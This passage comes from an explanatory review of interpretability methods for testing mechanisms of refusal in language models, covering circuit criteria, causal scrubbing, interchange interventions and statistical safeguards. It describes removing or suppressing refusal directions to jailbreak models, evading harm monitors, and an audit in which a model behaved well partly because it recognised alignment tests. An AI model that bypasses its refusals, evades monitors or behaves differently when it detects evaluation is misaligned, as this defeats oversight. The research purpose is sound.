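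This is good evidence that the directions affect refusal in partly different ways. It doesn't fully establish Wollschläger and colleagues' conclusion that the directions belong to separate mechanisms, because two directions can leave each other unchanged and still feed the same final gate. All the directions were also optimised towards the same target replies, a limitation they acknowledge. Directions trained to change an output can also work through pathways the model doesn't normally use. Wollschläger and colleagues partly address this concern by finding text that suppressed one of the directions, after which the model complied 36% of the time. Inputs can therefore affect that direction, though these inputs were specially optimised and not ordinary requests.

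A model can have several refusal directions without their being backups for one another. If each direction could sustain refusal alone, removing one wouldn't end it. But suppose the margin starts at −4 and two directions each add 3. The intact margin is 2, so the model refuses. Removing either direction lowers the margin to −1, so the model complies. Coalson and Hong make a similar argument. In four models, removing the usual refusal direction sharply increased compliance with harmful requests, so any redundancy among the other directions wasn't enough to preserve refusal.

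Their defensive training tries to create that redundancy by repeatedly finding a new refusal direction and training the model to refuse with all the directions found so far removed. It reduced average attack success to 1.6% across six kinds of jailbreak. After this training, removing a single direction may leave refusal unchanged even if the model normally uses that direction to refuse.

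## Stronger tests of a proposed refusal mechanism

Removing or forcing one component tests only that component, but a claim about a mechanism also describes how several components work together. Suppose a researcher proposes that harm detection feeds a gate, which selects a refusal opening. Then the gate's output should depend only on whether the request is harmful, and harm should affect the opening only through the gate. A strong test checks for cases where either prediction fails.

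The researcher first has to write the hypothesis as a small algorithm:

$$D = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if the request is harmful}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases} \qquad A = D, \qquad \text{opening} = \begin{cases}\text{refusal} & \text{if } A = 1\\ \text{compliance} & \text{if } A = 0\end{cases}$$

They also have to specify which part of the model plays each role. For example, $D$ might be a group of attention heads and $A$ a group of MLP neurons.

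### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

A circuit is the set of components and connections that is thought to produce a behaviour. To test one, researchers ablate everything outside it. *Interpretability in the Wild*, the study that found the name movers in GPT-2 small, evaluated its circuit on three criteria. Let $F(C)$ be the average score when only circuit $C$ is intact, and $F(M)$ the score of the whole model.

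- Faithfulness: $F(C)$ is close to $F(M)$, so the circuit alone behaves like the model.
- Completeness: for every subset $K$ of the circuit, $F(C \setminus K)$ is close to $F(M \setminus K)$, so the circuit and the model also respond alike to damage.
- Minimality: for every component $v$ in the circuit, there is some subset $K$ whose removal makes $v$ matter, so that $F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\}))$ differs clearly from $F(C \setminus K)$.

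In the four-unit model, either gate A or gate B is enough for refusal. A circuit with detector H, gate A and fluency unit G refuses the same requests as the whole model, so it is faithful. It isn't complete, because removing A stops the circuit from refusing while the whole model still refuses through B. Adding B makes the circuit complete. Removing A from this larger circuit has no effect on refusal, but A still passes the minimality test because removing it stops refusal once B is also gone. A unit that only made letters more formal would fail the test.

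*MIB* measures faithfulness on a scale where 0 is the fully ablated model and 1 is the intact one:

$$f = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Here $m$ is a logit difference. In the example where each gate adds 4 to a refusal margin that starts at −2, a circuit without gate B has a margin of 2 on harmful requests. Its faithfulness is $(2+2)/(6+2) = 0.5$, even though it refuses every request that the whole model refuses.

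Completeness is the hardest criterion to check because a circuit of 20 components has about a million subsets. Researchers have to sample these subsets or, as in conditional co-ablation, look for components that become important after others are ablated.

### Causal scrubbing

Ablating everything outside a circuit doesn't test what the components inside it represent. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) describes a method that does. The researcher supplies a graph of the model's computation, a graph of the proposed algorithm, and a correspondence between the two. The method then makes every swap of activations that should be harmless if the hypothesis is true. For the refusal hypothesis, one trial would go as follows:

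1. Pick a reference request, such as the one for the fake parking fine. The algorithm gives $A = 1$.
2. Pick a random request, such as a question about pancakes, and use its activations for everything that reaches the output without passing through the gate.
3. For the gate, pick another request with $A = 1$, such as one for a forged doctor's note.
4. For the detector that feeds the gate, pick yet another request that has the same value of $D$ as the forged note. Use its activations for the detector, and a random request's activations for all the gate's other inputs.
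5. Compute the gate from these inputs, compute the output, and record the refusal margin.

The researcher repeats this for many harmful and harmless reference requests. If the hypothesis is right, the average margins should match those of the intact model.

Suppose the model has two parallel gates, A and B, but the hypothesis includes only A. Gate B then takes its value from a random request, and since half the requests are harmful, it is on half the time. The average margin falls from 6 to 4 on harmful requests and rises from −2 to 0 on harmless ones. The gap shrinks from 8 to 4, so the hypothesis recovers half of the behaviour, while adding B to it recovers all of the behaviour.

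The method can also catch a wrong label. If the researcher claims that H detects illegality when it actually detects any harm, the method will treat cruel but legal requests as equivalent to harmless ones. Some harmless reference requests will then receive H's activation from a cruel request, and the model will refuse them. This works only if the dataset contains requests that are harmful but legal. Redwood Research acknowledges that causal scrubbing can't distinguish two features that always occur together in the data.

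The team tried the method on a small transformer that checks whether brackets are balanced. Under the hypothesis that three attention heads pass the important information to the output, the model recovered 93% of its performance. Adding claims about how those heads get their information lowered this to 72%, so some of the details were wrong or missing. In a two-layer model that continues repeated sequences, a simple hypothesis recovered 35%. Revising it, mostly by allowing information through more pathways, raised this to 86%. However, allowing more pathways also means testing less. A hypothesis under which everything matters would permit no swaps and score 100%, so a high score has to be read alongside the hypothesis.

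A false hypothesis can also pass. Suppose a model has a component that suppresses refusal on harmless requests that sound harmful. If the dataset contains only plainly harmful requests, that component can only lower the score. Leaving it out of the hypothesis could offset the omission of a real contributor. Redwood Research suggests letting an adversary add details to the hypothesis, choosing those that change the score most. A true hypothesis might also fail, because a single run can combine activations from dozens of inputs (up to 51 in the bracket experiment), creating an off-distribution state.

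### Causal abstraction and interchange interventions

Researchers use causal abstraction to check that swaps which should matter have the predicted effect, whereas causal scrubbing mainly checks that other swaps have no effect. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if the effects of interventions on the algorithm match those of the corresponding interventions on the network. This requires an alignment, which *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) defines as a division of the network's variables into groups. Each variable in the algorithm gets one group and a function that converts the group's activations into that variable's value. Any remaining network variables go into an unused group.

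The refusal hypothesis is easier to falsify if the test also covers the language of the reply. Suppose the model replies in the language of the request. The gate should then determine whether the model refuses, and the rest of the state should determine the language. An interchange intervention copies the activations aligned with the gate from a run on a source request into a run on a base request. The researcher makes the same change in the algorithm and compares its output with the model's.

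| Base request | Source request | Predicted opening |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless, French | Harmful, English | Refusal in French |
| Harmful, French | Harmless, English | Compliance in French |
| Harmless, English | Harmful, French | Refusal in English |
| Harmful, English | Harmful, French | Refusal in English |

Interchange-intervention accuracy, a measure introduced by Geiger and colleagues, is the share of pairs on which network and algorithm agree:

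$$\text{IIA} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{(b,s)} \mathbf{1}\big[\,\text{network}(b;\, Z \leftarrow Z(s)) = \text{algorithm}(b;\, A \leftarrow A(s))\,\big]$$

Here $b$ is the base request, $s$ is the source request, and $Z$ is the part of the state aligned with the gate. In distributed alignment search, researchers train a rotation of the state so that some of the rotated coordinates give the highest possible accuracy.

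The choice of pairs determines how informative the accuracy is. If every request were in English, copying the entire state just before the reply would score 100% without isolating a gate. In the pairs above, that copying would also transfer the source's language and so fail every row. An intervention that does nothing would pass the last row, and it would score 50% if the two requests had the same gate value in half of all pairs.

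*MIB* shows the problem with copying an entire state. It tested the hypothesis that models answer multiple-choice questions by first finding the position of the right choice, then retrieving its letter. In Gemma 2 2B, copying the full state at the best layer matched the algorithm on 100% of pairs for the letter but only 69% for the position, where distributed alignment search reached 96%.

### Features that pass by joining unrelated directions

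High accuracy can still be misleading. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes how an alignment can join two directions that the model doesn't connect, one that distinguishes the inputs and another that steers the output. A swap along a combination of the two can use the input difference to change the output, even if the model never uses it that way.

Suppose a model refuses requests because of alarming words, not harm. Its state is $(d, s)$, where $d$ tracks harm but has no effect on later computation, and $s$ tracks alarming words. The model refuses if $s$ is above zero, so it answers both a harmless, calmly worded request with state $(-3, -1)$ and a harmful, calmly worded one with state $(3, -1)$.

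We now swap the coordinate along $v = (1/\sqrt{2},\, 1/\sqrt{2})$, which is $-4/\sqrt{2}$ for the harmless request and $2/\sqrt{2}$ for the harmful one. Replacing the first with the second adds $(3, 3)$ to the harmless state and gives $(0, 2)$, so the model refuses. The hypothesis that harm feeds the gate predicts this refusal, but the harmful request itself doesn't produce one.

Makelov and colleagues' misleading direction worked through a unit that was always zero in ordinary runs. Here, $s$ is active in ordinary runs, so a search for dormant pathways might miss the problem. Two simple checks can reveal it. Copying $d$ alone changes nothing, and the model answers harmful requests when they are calmly worded. Researchers can easily lose the second check by accident. *MIB* excludes examples that the model gets wrong, which is reasonable when the aim is to explain correct answers. In a refusal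 study, the same filter would remove the harmful requests that the model answers, which are the ones that separate harm from alarming wording.

Sutter and colleagues report that distributed alignment search found such features with linear maps in two tasks, grammatical agreement and two-digit addition. They conclude that matching an algorithm under intervention is necessary but not sufficient for a faithful account. Their definition relies on the two directions being causally independent, and they admit that causal independence is hard to define in a real network. It would be especially hard to define for harm and refusal, since safety training presumably connects the two.

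### Many explanations can pass at once

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) counted the explanations that pass the usual tests in networks small enough to search exhaustively. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They ran every possible circuit on its own and looked for ways to read each circuit's neurons as logic gates. They found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly, with an average of 535.8 valid readings each.

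They also worked in the other direction, starting from two candidate algorithms and searching the network for places that matched them under interchange interventions. They found 159 perfect matches that couldn't be extended, including some for each algorithm. Across a larger set of networks, fewer than 2% had exactly one such match, and none had exactly one circuit reading. Wider networks had more explanations, though training a network on several logic functions at once left fewer.

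If a network has redundant parts, 85 circuits can each be sufficient for XOR without contradicting one another. They conflict when someone calls one of them *the* mechanism. Méloux and colleagues tested whether each circuit gave the right answers on its own, which measures faithfulness but not completeness. A completeness test would reject any circuit that leaves out a working backup. The competing algorithms are a more serious problem because they imply different intermediate computations.

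Méloux and colleagues discuss several responses to finding multiple explanations for the same behaviour. One is to accept them all as long as they predict and control the behaviour. Another is to prefer the simplest, but they doubt that one extra node is a good reason to reject an explanation, and in their experiments simplicity didn't narrow the candidates to one. They also consider stricter criteria that would require researchers to justify leaving components out. They concede that tiny networks may be unrepresentative, but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models should show why.

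Joshi and colleagues use the term "equivalence class" for explanations that a given set of experiments can't tell apart. Researchers studying refusal can narrow the class by finding an experiment for which the remaining hypotheses predict different results. For example, the hypothesis that the gate responds to harm and the hypothesis that it responds to alarming words make the same predictions for most public collections of harmful prompts, but different predictions for a calmly worded request to commit fraud.

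### When the alignment map can do anything

More explanations can also pass when the alignment between algorithm and network is more flexible. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that if researchers allow arbitrary nonlinear maps, any algorithm that solves a task can be matched perfectly to any network that solves it. The proof assumes, among other things, that each input produces a distinct internal state and that every output is reachable from every layer.

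In the refusal example, if every request has its own state, a sufficiently complex map can identify the base and source requests, retrieve the algorithm's output for that pair, and return a state that makes the network produce that output. The researcher would then credit the model with a computation that the map performs.

In the experiments, the team used nonlinear maps to reach 100% accuracy on the name-completion task in language models with random, untrained weights. Nonlinear maps also matched the algorithm to small trained models that couldn't do the task. Linear maps came close to perfect accuracy only in the fully trained model.

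*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) connects the theorem to an older philosophical worry that almost any physical system implements almost any computation under a suitable mapping. One reply is to allow only linear maps, which blocks this proof. However, *Parasite Features* shows that linear maps can also mislead, and models may encode some information nonlinearly.

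A better reply is that the theorem's perfect map may not generalise. The paper that proves the theorem describes the map as a form of extreme overfitting, and notes that the proof doesn't guarantee that anyone could learn it from limited data or that it would work on new inputs. This objection applies less to the experiments, which measured accuracy on held-out examples of the same kind. A stricter test for refusal would train the map on some categories of harm and test it on others. Researchers could also fit the same kind of map to an untrained copy of the model. If it scores as well there, the high accuracy is no evidence that training produced the mechanism.

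### Tests against known answers

Researchers can test their methods on models whose mechanism they already know. *MIB* trained a model to complete names using a specified circuit, then measured how well each method separated the circuit's connections from the rest. The best method, an attribution method with integrated gradients, had an AUROC of 0.81. Patching each connection exactly gave only 0.28, below the 0.44 from random scores. On GPT-2 small, however, the same patching method found circuits that matched the model's behaviour better than any other method's did. Reproducing a model's behaviour is different from finding the connections that produce it. *MIB* suggests two other reasons for patching's uneven results: the computation it requires limited the number of examples, and testing connections one at a time can miss their joint effects.

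Most of *MIB* uses ordinary models, whose true mechanisms nobody knows. It covers four kinds of task, including arithmetic and science questions. To make methods comparable, it fixes the pairs of inputs used for swaps and keeps a private test set. It scores circuit methods on how much behaviour their circuits recover at many sizes, which rewards circuits that are both faithful and small. Attribution and learned masks did best. Distributed alignment search was the best method overall for locating a variable from a proposed algorithm, and sparse autoencoder features were no better than neurons.

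Some proposed variables fit poorly whichever method is used. The hypothesis that Llama 3.1 8B carries the one when adding two-digit numbers reached at most 66% accuracy at any layer. Such a low score may mean that the method failed or that the model adds in some other way.

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports on a competition that used the benchmark. Averaging several attribution methods helped. Discarding connections whose estimated effect changed sign when the researchers resampled the data also helped, though this entry did much worse than standard attribution on one multiple-choice task. Nonlinear maps substantially improved methods for locating variables, but that gain is hard to interpret without a control, given the results with untrained models.

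Neither the benchmark nor the competition includes refusal. A useful test would train models to refuse through a known detector and two known gates, then ask researchers who haven't seen the design to recover it. Liu and Chen's planted pathways served a similar purpose for off-distribution effects. There would be little reason to trust a method elsewhere if it failed this test, but a method that passed could still fail on a real chat model, because planted mechanisms may be tidier than those that ordinary training produces.

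### Selection, multiple tests and early stopping

When researchers search thousands of components, some can appear to affect refusal by chance, even if every intervention is sound. Suppose 1,000 components have no effect on refusal, and measurement noise has a standard deviation of 0.1. The largest measured effect will typically be about 0.32, but that component's expected effect on fresh prompts is zero. Researchers should therefore use one set of prompts to choose the component, layer, score and intervention strength, and another to estimate the effect. Holding out whole categories of harm, as Foo and Lee did, is stricter than holding out individual prompts.

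Significance thresholds also need adjusting. If a researcher tests 10,000 irrelevant neurons at the 5% level, about 500 will pass. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, giving 0.000005, which makes even one false positive unlikely but may miss weak contributors. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure instead limits the expected share of false positives among the neurons that pass. It sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest and keeps the first $k$, where $k$ is the largest rank for which

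$$p_{(k)} \leq \frac{k}{m}\,q$$

With $q = 0.1$ and 10,000 neurons, the procedure keeps at least 40 neurons if the 40th smallest p-value is no more than 0.0004. The procedure suits a first screen because later experiments can remove the false positives.

Preregistration helps with choices that a correction for multiple comparisons can't account for. Before seeing the test data, researchers record the hypothesis, the score, the controls and the result that would count against the hypothesis. For example, Foo and Lee had a decision rule that required them to call the result of their strictest control ambiguous.

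Another problem arises when researchers check results as they come in and stop once the effect looks significant. Checking at the 5% level after each of five equal batches raises the chance of a false positive to about 14%. Asiaee addresses this with a method called Certified Interventional Fidelity. It starts by defining the quantity under study as an average,

$$\theta = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim P,\; I \sim Q}\,[\,s(x, I)\,]$$

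where $P$ is a stated distribution of inputs, $Q$ is a stated distribution of interventions, and $s$ is a score with a fixed range, such as 1 when the model behaves as predicted and 0 when it doesn't. The method then produces a sequence of intervals $C_1, C_2, \dots$ that satisfies

$$\Pr(\theta \in C_n \text{ for every } n) \geq 1 - \alpha$$

With $\alpha = 0.05$, there is at least a 95% chance that every interval in the sequence contains the true value. Researchers can therefore check the interval after each trial and stop whenever they like.

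The method also lets researchers concentrate their tests on suspected failures. Suppose role-play prompts make up 10% of the stated distribution but half of the prompts tested. Each role-play result then gets a weight of $0.1/0.5 = 0.2$, and every other result a weight of $0.9/0.5 = 1.8$, so the weighted average still describes the stated distribution. In Asiaee's experiments on image classifiers and the name-mover circuit, intervals that adapt to the variance needed 10 to 30 times less testing than a simpler version. Some apparent differences between methods lacked statistical support.

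A certificate of this kind is only as good as the distributions and score it uses. It could show precisely that a swap works on 97% of ordinary harmful requests, even if the swap depends on a parasite feature. It also does not cover jailbreaks outside the stated distribution.

### What a monitor, an edit and an assurance need

These tests are expensive, and how many of them a claim needs depends on its use.

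A monitor that reads a component to flag harmful requests must stay accurate when the requests change and when people try to evade it. Random held-out prompts are a weak test of this. The probes that Wang, Wei and colleagues studied did well on such prompts but much worse on new datasets. A better test uses attack types that developers left out of training, and attackers who know how the monitor works. The monitored component doesn't have to cause refusal. A harm signal that stays high when a jailbreak suppresses refusal may be more useful to a monitor than the refusal direction.

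An edit needs to change refusal reliably at the strength developers will use and across the range of requests the model will receive. It also needs to pass the specificity test, since a change that strengthens refusal may damage arithmetic or make the model decline harmless questions. If adding a vector makes a model refuse dangerous requests and changes little else, it doesn't matter much that the model normally refuses through a different mechanism.

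Assuring that refusal will hold requires much more evidence, because the assurance covers requests that nobody has tried. If a model refuses all of 300 randomly sampled harmful requests, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 1%. Lowering that bound to 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 requests without a failure. These bounds apply only to requests sampled in the same way, so they don't cover requests from users who search for failures.

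Knowing the mechanism could help fill this gap, but only if developers also know which inputs can keep the detector off, whether the model can comply even when the gate is on, and whether any backup works under the same attack. They would also need to test new kinds of prompt, such as other languages, long conversations and requests split into harmless-looking steps. Showing that one gate is necessary for refusal can even be bad news, because it means an attack on that gate alone would succeed.

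### Usefulness as the measure

Some researchers think this search for the true mechanism is too ambitious. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) explains why its interpretability team gave up on near-complete reverse engineering. The team recommends choosing an important goal and measuring progress with a proxy task, a concrete test on today's models that should track the goal. The team reports that it learned little from months of trying to lower the reconstruction error of sparse autoencoders, and much more from testing whether they helped with practical tasks. For example, it had predicted that classifiers built on autoencoder features would work better on unfamiliar data, but this mostly proved false.

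Google DeepMind's main example of the pragmatic approach is an audit of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model behaved perfectly in alignment tests, partly because it recognised them as tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a vector associated with that recognition, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose from 0% to about 8%. They only partly understood the model, and the vector came from a single pair of prompts, so the result is a strong argument that partial understanding can be enough for an auditor. The main confound is that the vector might have contained concepts related to misbehaviour and so caused the behaviour it seemed to reveal. Google DeepMind acknowledges this possibility but doubts that it happened. Ruling it out takes the same specificity controls that a refusal edit needs, so the pragmatic approach doesn't avoid causal questions.

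The team counts predicting the result of an intervention as a proxy task and gives refusal as an example. If a single direction mediates refusal, removing it should jailbreak the model. Arditi and colleagues confirmed this prediction, but their result did not settle whether that direction was the only one mediating refusal.

The usual objection is that a proxy stops tracking its goal once people optimise for it. Google DeepMind raises this itself, giving the example of a lie detector that scores well because it catches only explicit admissions. *Balancing rigor and utility a review of a pragmatic vision* supports the change of direction but sees this drift as a risk throughout. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* is more critical and argues that when researchers pursue both understanding and a metric, the metric takes priority. One critic in the comments on *A pragmatic vision for interpretability*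 objected that choosing work by its expected impact steers people away from deep science. Another commenter replied that most progress is incremental.

Joshi and colleagues offer a more useful reply for claims about refusal. They accept proxy tasks but want researchers to state when success on them should carry over to other settings. If a vector strengthens refusal on today's jailbreaks, a developer can reasonably use it against similar ones. To expect it to work against a new kind of attack, the developer needs a reason to think the attack will leave the relevant part of the mechanism unchanged, and a score on the old jailbreaks doesn't provide one.
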